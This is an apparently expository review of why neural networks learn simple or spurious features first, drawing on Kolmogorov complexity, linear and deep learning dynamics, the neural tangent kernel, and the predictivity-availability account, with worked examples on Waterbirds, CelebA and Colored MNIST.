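The next step is to explain why colour solutions take up so much space. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Scimeca and colleagues use an earlier result by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, according to which the probability p(f) that random weights produce the function f obeys

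p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of the function and a and b are constants. Each additional bit of complexity lowers the upper limit on the probability by a factor of 2^a. If a short program can classify images by colour but only a long one can classify them by orientation, functions that use orientation should be much rarer among random networks.

They define the complexity of a feature as the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), of any function f that labels the training images by that feature with almost no error. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so they use the number of parameters in a network as a substitute. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on one feature at a time and looked for the smallest network with a training error below 1%. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Networks with up to 273,000 parameters failed to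 get below 1% error on orientation.

### Do the estimates predict the order or restate it?

The estimates match the order in which networks rely on the features. The measurements of flatness and basin size match it less well:

| Measurement | Coloured shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, strongest first | colour, scale, shape, orientation | ethnicity, gender, age |
| Smallest network that fits, smallest first | colour, scale, shape, orientation | not estimated |
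| Basin of attraction, largest first | colour, shape, scale, orientation | ethnicity, gender, age |
| Curvature of the loss | steepest around orientation | steepest around gender |

Two mismatches weaken the link between volume and preference. Networks prefer scale to shape, although shape solutions have a larger basin, and they prefer gender to age, although the loss is steeper around gender solutions. The measurements also describe only the surroundings of particular solutions, while the theory is about the total volume of all solutions of each kind.

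The complexity estimates come from networks trained on one feature at a time, while the ranking of how heavily networks rely on each feature comes from networks trained on four features that all predict the label. The procedure doesn't force the two to agree, so the estimates count as a prediction of the ranking. But there is only one ranking of four features to check, and a random ranking would match it one time in 24.

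The estimates also measure something other than program length. The researchers found each network by training it, so a feature counts as complex if gradient descent cannot fit it with a small network, even when one exists that would work. The clearest example is the rule about an odd number of ones, which is short but hard to learn. A preference for features with low estimated complexity is therefore partly a preference for features that are easy to learn. Orientation may have come last because the networks could barely learn it, even though the researchers had merged orientations that look identical, such as a square turned by 90 degrees.

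The formula predicts little about how strong a preference will be. It sets an upper limit on how common complex functions can be, but does not guarantee that simple ones are common. Without values for a and b, it fits the transformer's near-total reliance on colour and ResNet20's weaker reliance equally well.

Mingard and colleagues provide better evidence that the abundance of simple functions affects the result of training, because they deliberately varied that abundance. They estimated the complexity of a function on seven binary inputs by compressing the list of its 128 outputs, which requires no training. They drew the starting weights of a ten-layer network from either a narrow or a wide range, and the wide range made complex functions more common among random networks.

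They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors. There are 2^64 functions that fit such a training set. The networks with narrow starting weights usually settled on functions simpler than the target, while those with wide starting weights settled on more complex ones. When the target was simple, the networks with wide starting weights also made more errors on the other inputs. Gradient descent found each function about as often as one would by sampling weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. This supports the volume account for whole functions on binary inputs, but the experiment did not include competing features in images.

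Gradient descent may also favour simple functions because they need smaller weights, even if they do not fill more of weight space. In the proof by Morwani and colleagues, training converges on the network that separates the classes by the largest margin for weights of a fixed total size, and that network uses only the simplest feature. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small is a strong bias towards functions with short programs.

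None of these experiments shows which definition of simplicity gives the best forecast. Colour is the easiest feature to read from an untrained network and also needs the fewest parameters, so the preference for it fits both explanations. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on what "simple" means and lists definitions including the number of straight pieces, readability before training and Kolmogorov complexity. Paren expects them to agree closely in practice, except on specially constructed functions. If so, the choice between them would matter less for forecasting, but it would be harder to discover which property causes the preference. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares networks with an ideal compressor of the data, which takes into account the amount of training data as well as the complexity of the feature.

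Later work also suggests that architecture can matter. Scimeca and colleagues found that three architectures preferred features in the same order, and inferred that the order depends only on the features. But according to Paren, Teney and colleagues traced the preference for simple functions to common design choices, and built networks with special activation functions that prefer complex ones. In Paren's own experiments, longer strings of bits made odd-or-even rules harder to learn for both a transformer and a fully connected network, but more so for the transformer.

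## Why does gradient descent fit some correlations before others?

The simplest model that gradient descent can train is a linear one, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A short calculation gives its whole course of training and shows that even this model fits some correlations before others.

### The rule for a linear model

Let x be the list of input values, w the list of weights and y the target, so that the model's answer is w·x. Training lowers the average of ½(w·x − y)². If the inputs average zero, the gradient of this loss is Σ(w − w*), where w* is the best possible list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. One step subtracts ηΣ(w − w*) from the weights and leaves an error of

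(I − ηΣ)(w − w*)

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it is stretched, which equals the variance of the data in that direction. Each training step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, regardless of the error in other directions. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^t of the initial error remains, or roughly exp(−ηλt) when ηλ is small.

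Take η = 0.1. In a direction with λ = 4, the remaining error is exp(−0.4t), which falls to 10% after about 6 steps. In a direction with λ = 1, it takes about 23 steps. (The exact formula gives 5 and 22.)

The eigenvalues depend only on the inputs. The labels determine how much there is to learn in each direction, but not how fast the model learns it. Doubling the values of a feature quadruples its variance, so the model learns it four times as fast. A hundred pixels that always brighten and darken together have a hundred times the variance of one pixel. The model can therefore learn a background that covers most of a photograph much sooner than it learns a beak, even if the beak predicts the label better.

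### When the features are correlated

Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. The spurious feature is +2 or −2 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the examples, which gives the two features a correlation of 0.8. With the spurious feature first, the covariance matrix is

[[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]]

Its eigenvalues are about 4.69 and 0.31. The leading eigenvector is about (0.92, 0.40), so the model first learns a mixture of the two features that is mostly the spurious one. At η = 0.1, the model needs about 5 steps to learn 90% of the component in this direction, and about 75 steps for the other direction.

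The best weights are 0 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. The table shows how the weights change during training when both start at zero. The last column shows the model's output for a minority example with a spurious feature of +2 and a core feature of −1, for which the correct output is −1.

| Step | Spurious weight | Core weight | Answer on the minority example |
|---|---|---|---|
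| 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.32 |
| 14 | 0.24 | 0.46 | +0.02 |
| 15 | 0.23 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| 75 | 0.04 | 0.92 | −0.85 |

For the first 14 steps, the model classifies every majority example correctly and misclassifies every minority example. From step 15, it classifies all of them correctly. The spurious weight rises and then falls, so the spurious feature dominates early, but the model relies on a different feature at the end.

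The correction depends entirely on the 10% of examples in which the features disagree. If they always agreed, the covariance matrix would be [[4, 2], [2, 1]], with eigenvalues of 5 and 0. Gradient descent doesn't change the weights in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0. The weights would stop at 0.4 and 0.2, and because the spurious feature's values are twice as large, it would contribute 0.8 of the answer and the core feature 0.2. The model would follow the spurious feature whenever the two conflicted, however long it trained. The diagonal training sets of Scimeca and colleagues put networks in the same position, since no training example shows which feature matters.

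### Depth makes learning sudden

A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. It can only compute what a single layer could, but it learns differently because its layers multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved the equations for how such networks learn and found long plateaus followed by rapid improvement.

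*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the solution to a network that maps the name of a living thing to its properties. In its small example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the properties include moving, flying and swimming. A singular value decomposition splits the associations between items and properties into modes. Each mode links one distinction among the items, such as animal or plant, with the properties that go with it. The mode's singular value s measures the strength of this link. The animal–plant mode has a larger s than the bird–fish mode because it accounts for more of the data.

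With two layers and small starting weights, the strength a of a mode in the network grows as

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε)

where ε is its starting value and τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. The network needs a time of about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε) to learn the mode, so learning time is roughly inversely proportional to strength. With a single layer, the time is τ·ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s. For ε = 0.001, a two-layer network learns a mode of strength 2 in 3.8τ and one of strength 1 in 6.9τ. A single layer takes 7.6τ and 6.9τ.

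The transitions are sudden because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights. While both sets of weights are small, neither changes much, and as they grow they speed each other up. In the same example, the mode of strength 1 takes 2.4τ to reach 10% of its final value and another 2.2τ to reach 90%. Starting from a value a thousand times smaller increases the time to reach 10% to 5.8τ, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ.

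Between transitions, the network can make predictions that contradict its training data. Of the four items, only the canary can fly, so after learning only what all four have in common, the network gives each of them a score of ¼ for flying. The animal–plant mode then raises the score to ½ for both animals and lowers it to 0 for the plants. The salmon's score rises because being an animal is correlated with flying in this data. The bird–fish mode later raises the canary's score to 1 and lowers the salmon's to 0, which corrects the error without any change in the training data.

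Saxe and colleagues proved that a single-layer network never shows such illusions, but they assumed that the inputs are almost uncorrelated. With correlated inputs, as in the two-feature example above, even a single layer gives the spurious feature a weight that rises and then falls. The assumption limits what their theory can explain about shortcuts, since the background and the bird in Waterbirds are correlated. Waterbirds also has only two classes, which a single mode separates, so the theory gives no sequence of modes for it. The theory does show that learning speed in a single layer depends on how much the inputs vary, while in a deep network it also depends on how strongly they vary with the labels.

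*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account of plateaus to other architectures, including convolutional networks and simplified forms of attention. A saddle point is a place where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The best solution for a small network is still a point of zero gradient in a larger one, usually a saddle. Training can therefore pass close to the best solution with one unit (a neuron, convolutional filter or attention head), then the best with two, and so on, with a plateau at each.

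In the linear case, the weights along each mode grow early in training in proportion to e^(st), where s is the mode's strength and t is training time, so the strongest mode soon becomes much larger than the rest. If the weights start at a size of 0.001 and the second mode is half as strong as the first, the second has grown to only about 0.03 when the first reaches about 1. For networks whose units depend quadratically on their weights, including simplified attention, Zhang and colleagues found instead that one unit gets ahead of the others because of its random starting weights. Knowing the data is therefore not enough to predict which unit will lead.

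There is less evidence for ordinary deep networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs. It proves that one mode dominates the deeper layers in the best direction for leaving the first saddle, with the largest singular value of layer ℓ at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This lower bound reaches 2 only at layer 16.

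### Changing the update rule changes the order

If gradient descent causes the order, a different way of updating the weights should change it. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested this in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon is a newer training method that adjusts each matrix of weight changes so that its nonzero singular values are all about 1, which removes the advantage of the strong modes. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns all modes at the same speed, and the weak ones finish first because they don't have to grow as much.

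They then trained convolutional networks on MNIST images, each with one added pixel whose position indicated the digit. When tested on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwritten one, the network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent mostly relied on the handwriting, while the one trained with Muon mostly relied on the pixel. Both had trained on the same images, so the data alone did not determine which feature a network used.

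The researchers also varied the brightness of the pixel. At low brightness, gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. At high brightness, Muon did better. This is consistent with the linear rule. A brighter pixel has more variance, so gradient descent, which prefers the strongest feature, is more likely to rely on it as a shortcut than on a faint one.

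### The neural tangent kernel

The linear rule carries over to nonlinear networks if one follows the network's answers instead of its weights. A training step on one photograph also changes the answers on others, and the neural tangent kernel measures by how much. For inputs x and x′, and a network f with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, it is

K(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

Σₚ means a sum over all the weights. The kernel is large when changing the same weights moves both answers in the same direction. For a linear model, the derivative with respect to each weight is the corresponding input value, so K(x, x′) = x·x′. The table of these values for all pairs of training examples has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a factor equal to the number of examples, so the linear rule is a special case.

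*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved that it stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the architecture and the scale of the random starting weights determine the kernel before training begins. Its eigenfunctions take the place of the eigenvectors, and each is a pattern of answers across the inputs, such as positive for water backgrounds and negative for land. With squared loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time, so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

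For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues estimated the kernel's three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction was almost constant, so a very wide network would learn the average answer about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. They then trained finite-width networks on a target that required a change along only the second eigenfunction. Networks with 10,000 neurons per layer stayed close to the predicted path, while those with 100 strayed further and converged faster, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

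*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) extended the rule to wide but finite networks and showed that patterns with small eigenvalues need more training examples and wider networks, as well as more time. In the fully connected networks that theorists usually study, smooth functions tend to have larger eigenvalues, which could explain why Rahaman and colleagues saw slow waves learned before fast ones.

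Applying the kernel to shortcuts requires a proof that the spurious feature has a large eigenvalue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves this for linear networks when the data form clusters and most examples belong to the clusters with the spurious feature. Suppose two clusters have centres at distance 1 from the origin, at right angles to each other, and each cluster has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. If the clusters hold 95% and 5% of the examples, the eigenvalues are 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05 and 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the network learns the direction of the larger cluster seven times as fast.

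Unlike in the two-feature example, that direction also keeps more influence after training. In the final linear model, the weight for a cluster with share π and variance v has magnitude π/(v + π), which is 0.90 for the large cluster and 0.33 for the small one. If the variance were 0.001, the magnitudes would be 1.00 and 0.98. Lim and colleagues conclude that a lasting imbalance comes from both the sizes of the clusters and the spread within them. When the points are widely scattered, the small cluster makes up too little of the average loss to offset the errors that a large weight would cause elsewhere.

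Maps for a small nonlinear network show which parts of an image each eigenfunction responds to. On Waterbirds, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues responded to the background. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, they responded to the edges of the face or the background rather than to the hair. The maps agree with the theory, but they don't measure how much a fully trained network relies on each part of the image.

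Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the spurious feature to come first in the fixed-kernel setting:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here α is the share of examples in the majority groups, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. When the condition holds, the network's expected answer is wrong for every minority example during an initial period. To be learned first, the spurious feature must be about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and twice as strong when α = 0.75. When α = 0.5, it is never learned first.

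Fazla and Hashemi do not strictly define "strength", so the condition cannot yet predict anything for photographs. But if strength means variance, the condition matches the two-feature example, where β_s(2α − 1) is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and β_c is 1. After one step, the two features contribute 0.32 and 0.10 to the answer, respectively.

### What a fixed kernel leaves out

A network with a fixed kernel can only reweight similarities that it had before training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) takes the usual view that such a network is a fixed feature extractor and does not learn features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes this and proposes a definition under which features evolve even while the kernel stays constant. The disagreement is partly about how to define a feature. Under either definition, a constant kernel has constant eigenvalues, so the order of learning is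 fixed from the start.

In real networks, the kernel changes during training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) trained a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 normally up to a chosen point, then held the kernel fixed and continued training. The kernel changed fastest at the beginning, and after three or four epochs it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of 3. Kernels taken 15% to 45% of the way through training performed as well as the full network.

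The kernel changes most early in training, which makes early learning harder to predict from the initial kernel. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) describes how the kernel becomes more aligned with the labels as training proceeds, which speeds up learning. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) describes cases in which most of this alignment happens before the loss has fallen noticeably. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that a larger learning rate leaves the kernel's leading eigenvectors more closely aligned with the target. The fixed-kernel theory doesn't account for this effect because it assumes a very small learning rate.

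If a spurious feature predicts most of the labels, a kernel that turns towards the labels may also turn towards that feature. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a formula for how this happens. For each training image, they measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's answer. Multiplying these sensitivities in pairs and averaging over the images gives a matrix called the average gradient outer product. Their hypothesis is that

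WᵀW ∝ average gradient outer product

where W holds the weights of a layer and WᵀW describes how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. (For deeper layers, the sensitivities are to the layer's input instead of the pixels.) A feature that already affects the answer gets amplified, which lets it affect the answer more.

In the two-feature example, the weights after one step are 0.16 and 0.10, so their squares are in the ratio 2.56 to 1. If this feedback scaled each input's variance by its squared weight, ignoring the pairwise terms, the spurious feature's variance would go from 4 times the other feature's to about 10 times.

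Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared two networks trained to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They left the first layer of one network at its random starting weights and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new images, and its first layer came to amplify the pixels around the eyes, where glasses appear. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two sides of the formula was above 0.85 in the layers of a network with five hidden layers.

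The same process can amplify a shortcut. A network trained to detect lipstick reached 90.79% accuracy, but its first layer mainly amplified the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, and replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. People who wear lipstick may often wear eye make-up too, which would make the eyes useful for predicting lipstick in this dataset.

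In another of their experiments, the network learned the shortcut late, the reverse of the usual order. They trained it on 500 pictures of airplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network first reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images and about 80% on the test images, with little change in its first layer. With further training, the first layer began to amplify the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. The rule about variance would suggest a slow start, because the star covered few pixels, but the star's later dominance required the features to change. The higher test accuracy reflected growing reliance on the shortcut, presumably because the test images had the star too.

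When a network's features change during training, it also no longer learns each direction independently of the others. For example, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the spurious feature competes with the core feature in a nonlinear task.

The formula of Radhakrishnan and colleagues does not hold for all networks. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of it for linear networks with L layers, in which the first layer's WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. They also built nonlinear networks that violate the formula while fitting their training data arbitrarily closely. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) argues that the formula does not follow from the basic principles of training, and derives an alternative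 for networks whose training penalises large weights. That alternative holds only once training has converged, so it constrains which features a network ends up with but not the order in which it learns them.

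## Can an easy feature beat a more reliable one?

In the earlier two-feature linear example, the larger, less reliable spurious feature dominated at first but had almost no weight by the end of training. In nonlinear networks, an early reliance on such a feature does not always fade. Hermann and Lampinen found cases in which a network relied on a feature linearly related to the label, even though a nonlinearly related feature was more reliable.

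Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain such cases by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. A background that fills the picture may be less predictive than a small beak but more available. Researchers can't directly set the two properties separately in photographs, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data.

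### Data with adjustable features

Each example begins with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each hidden number equals yμ plus random noise with a variance of 1, where μ is a constant chosen for that feature. The feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that the sign of z matches the label:

ρ = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2))

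Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. If μ is 0, the feature is right half the time, and if μ is about 1.28, it is right 90% of the time.

The network doesn't receive the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list x of 100 input values:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Each w is a random unit vector in the input space, and each α is the feature's amplification. A larger α_s spreads the shortcut's values over a wider range without changing how often the shortcut is right. Amplification also represents repetition, as when many pixels carry the same information. Only the ratio α_s/α_c matters for the comparison.

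The generator can also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing its input values through one or more layers of a random network before adding them to x. The information is still in x, but the trained network has to undo more layers to recover it.

Relying on a spurious feature is not always a mistake in this setting, because the best possible classifier often uses both features. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far a network departs from that classifier. They test it on 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c, and in half of them the two features point to different labels. With the network's answers ŷ coded as +1 and −1, its reliance on the shortcut is

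reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

A network with a positive bias relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still rely more on the core feature. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, and their noise has a correlation of 0.6, as in most of the experiments. The optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0, and so a bias of about 0.67.

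### Amplification can outweigh reliability

The main experiments kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. The researchers trained an eight-layer fully connected network on 3,200 examples for 100 epochs, ten times for each setting. When both features were right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it could rely more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less reliable. For example, a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 with an amplification ratio of 64 produced a bias. The results were similar when the noise correlation was 0.4 or 0.8.

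Nesting had a similar effect. When both features were equally amplified, networks preferred the shortcut if recovering the core feature meant undoing more layers.

Linear networks showed much less bias than networks with nonlinear units, for example when both features had a predictivity of 0.9 and the amplification ratio was 32. The definition of bias partly explains this. The optimal classifier here is linear, and the researchers found it by least squares. They also trained the networks on squared error, so a linear network should approach the optimal classifier as training converges, whatever the amplification. A nonlinear network can fit the training examples with many other functions. The bias also grew with the number of layers.

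To test the idea on images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in a picture. The hidden number z_s determined the circle's colour, and z_c determined the square's. They made the circle more available by enlarging it from a base size of 400 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, to as much as five times that. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, from random weights.

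When the colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. At four times the base size, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was the less reliable feature. Both features were patches of colour, so the bias was due to size alone.

### Birds, faces and backgrounds

The researchers then varied the background's predictivity in Waterbirds while keeping the bird's at 0.99. They trained ResNet-18 from random weights on 1,200 images and tested it on images where bird and background agreed or conflicted. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the matching images and fell sharply on the conflicting ones. The accuracy of an optimal classifier that knew the bird and the background in each image would have changed much less.

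A second task used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The core feature was whether people had labelled the face "attractive", and the non-core feature was whether the person was smiling. Again, the networks used the smile more than its reliability warranted.

The comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, however, because the optimal classifier is given the type of bird, while the networks have to learn to recognise it from 1,200 photographs. A network that can recognise only some of the birds can reasonably use the background for the rest. Part of what the researchers call availability may therefore be how many examples a network needs to learn a feature, and the gap could shrink with more training images.

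In further experiments, they changed the images to make the background less available:

- They enlarged the bird, which also left less room for the background.
- They divided the picture into a grid of nine cells with the bird in the centre, and removed between one and eight of the background cells.
- They turned the background grey.
- They blurred the background or added noise to it.

Each of these changes made networks rely more on the bird and raised their accuracy on conflicting images. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. They also tested a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, training only its final layer on the birds. This network was also sensitive to the changes, although pretraining seemed to reduce its dependence on the background.

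Removing cells is a cleaner test than enlarging the bird, because a larger bird is also easier to recognise. The effect of grey backgrounds suggests that networks used the background's colour as well as its extent. Maps of which pixels influenced the answers support this account, since a network trained on large birds responded mainly to the bird and one trained on smaller birds mainly to the background.

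### How much amplification is enough?

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for when availability should outweigh predictivity. It applies to a very wide network with one hidden layer, where the neural tangent kernel approximates training. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of the two features, and let μ₁ and μ₂ set their predictivities as before.

The sensitivity ζ_i describes how strongly the network's function depends on feature i. To define it, the researchers multiply the amplification of feature i by b_i and compare the function before and after the change. Their score γ is 1 if the two functions have the same shape, even if one is larger overall. ζ_i is a derivative of γ with respect to b_i, taken at b₁ = b₂ = 1.

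In a linear network, |ζ₁| − |ζ₂| is zero for derivatives of every order. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the first eight derivatives are also the same for both features. The ninth differs:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

Only the factor a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. The direction of the availability bias is therefore the sign of

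(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature, and a negative sign means a bias towards the less available one. When both features are equally predictive, the sign is positive whenever their amplifications differ.

μ is about 1.28 for a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 and about 1.04 for a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85. The shortcut should beat the core feature once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04 ≈ 1.24 times as large. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.75 needs a ratio of about 1.9, and one with a predictivity of 0.60 needs about 5.1.

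These thresholds are far below the ratios of 32 and 64 in the experiments with lists of numbers. At a ratio of 64, the rule would favour even a shortcut that is right 51% of the time, so finding a bias at that ratio reveals little about where the threshold lies. The circle with four times the base area is closer to the threshold, because repeating a value across four times as many pixels doubles the length of the input vector, which corresponds to an amplification of about 2.

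The rule also gives only the direction of the bias, and the effect behind it can be extremely small. According to the same equations, if a₁μ₁ = a₂μ₂, doubling one amplification lowers γ only from 1 to about 0.9999998. Such a small change cannot explain the strong biases in the experiments, which also used deeper networks of finite width.

The derivation also approximates the exact kernel of a ReLU network with a quadratic formula and assumes that the noise in the features is close to zero. The researchers checked the quadratic formula by simulating the exact kernel on 50 training examples, and the direction of the bias followed the same trend. But the noise in that simulation had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 1 in the experiments. With so little noise, both features predict the label almost perfectly, and a μ of 1.28 no longer means that a feature is right 90% of the time.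 The figure of 1.24 is therefore a rough guide at best.

When the noise is near zero, a linear network can learn only one pattern. Changing the amplification makes that pattern larger or smaller, which does not affect γ. But the more amplified feature still contributes more to the network's answer. If the features are equally predictive and a₁ is twice a₂, the first feature contributes four times as much as the second, as in the earlier example where the two features always agreed. The theorem therefore does not imply that a linear network would rely on the two features equally in a conflict test.

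Lim and colleagues call the assumption of low noise "somewhat risky" because real images are widely scattered. In both their linear analysis and a small ReLU network, they found that larger clusters gained extra influence only when the points within them were spread out, an effect that an analysis without noise misses. Lim and colleagues count all of a feature's influence on the answer, while Hermann and colleagues count only the excess over the optimal classifier, so the first group can call a linear network biased when the second calls it unbiased.

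### Is availability a circular explanation?

Hermann and colleagues define availability as whatever makes a model likely to use a feature "more so than a purely statistical account would predict". If the only evidence that a background is available is that networks rely on it too much, then calling it available doesn't explain why they do.

The objection doesn't apply to the artificial data, because the researchers choose the amplification before training. It does apply to the first Waterbirds experiment, where they infer that the background is more available because predictivity cannot explain the network's behaviour. The experiments with altered backgrounds are better evidence, because the researchers first guess what makes a background available and then test that guess. But these experiments don't provide a number for comparing the availability of a background and a bird in a new dataset.

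One such number comes from the data alone, so it cannot be circular. In a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label 90% of the time, Li and colleagues calculated that colour accounts for 25.43% of the variation in the raw pixel values. Because this calculation uses no network, it does not account for the architecture, and a feature with a large variance may still be hard for a particular network to use.

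Lim and colleagues measure availability with the neural tangent kernel, which depends on both the network and the data. Let K be the table of kernel values for a sample of training images, with eigenvectors v_i of length 1 and eigenvalues λ_i. Let g be the list of labels, each +1 or −1, that a feature would assign to those images. The availability of g is

A(K, g) = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·g)² / (|g|² √(Σⱼ λⱼ²))

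The score is high if g lies mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the patterns the network learns fastest. If a kernel had only two nonzero eigenvalues, 4 and 3, a list of labels along the first eigenvector would score 4/5 = 0.8 and one along the second would score 3/5 = 0.6.

In some tests, the score behaved as a measure of availability should. When Lim and colleagues enlarged a patch in the corner of MNIST digits from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square, its score rose. In a dataset where most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on the animals' colour, and the labels based on colour scored higher than the true ones both early and late in training. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the true labels, which scored higher.

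On Colored MNIST, with colour matching the label 95% of the time, the score for colour was about 0.1 higher than the score for the true labels after 1,000 training steps. Early in training, the network's test answers matched colour better than the true labels, so the network learned the higher-scoring feature first. Colour did not remain dominant, and by the end of training the network classified about 92% of the test images correctly, compared with more than 98% for a network trained on ordinary digits.

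The score is not completely separate from predictivity, though. It rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

### The Waterbirds results

For Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-18 and gave each of the four groups the label that the network predicted most often on that group's test images. They used this label, which they call the shortcut label, rather than simply measuring the background.

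| Test images | Share classified as waterbirds | Shortcut label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 92.7% | waterbird |
| Waterbirds on land | 47.2% | landbird |
| Landbirds on water | 24.0% | landbird |
| Landbirds on land | 0.6% | landbird |

The shortcut label counts an image as a waterbird only if it shows both a waterbird and a water background, so it mixes the core feature with the spurious one. It differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land, where the network's answers were split almost evenly between the two labels. Across the test set, the network's answers matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%.

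The shortcut label also had higher availability. After 1,000 training steps (about 27 epochs), the gap was 0.015 with the usual cross-entropy loss, but the spread across five runs was 0.045, three times as large. The gap was 0.018 with both squared error and a third loss, with spreads of 0.008 and 0.006 respectively. The third loss discouraged large outputs, which should weaken the tendency to separate the classes by the widest possible margin. The network still depended on the shortcut under this loss, so Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for wide margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning.

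These results only partly answer the circularity objection. The formula for availability doesn't use the network's answers, but the researchers used those answers to decide which label to measure. They also calculated the kernel during training, after it had started to adapt to the data. To make a prediction, they would have to name the candidate features and score them before training.

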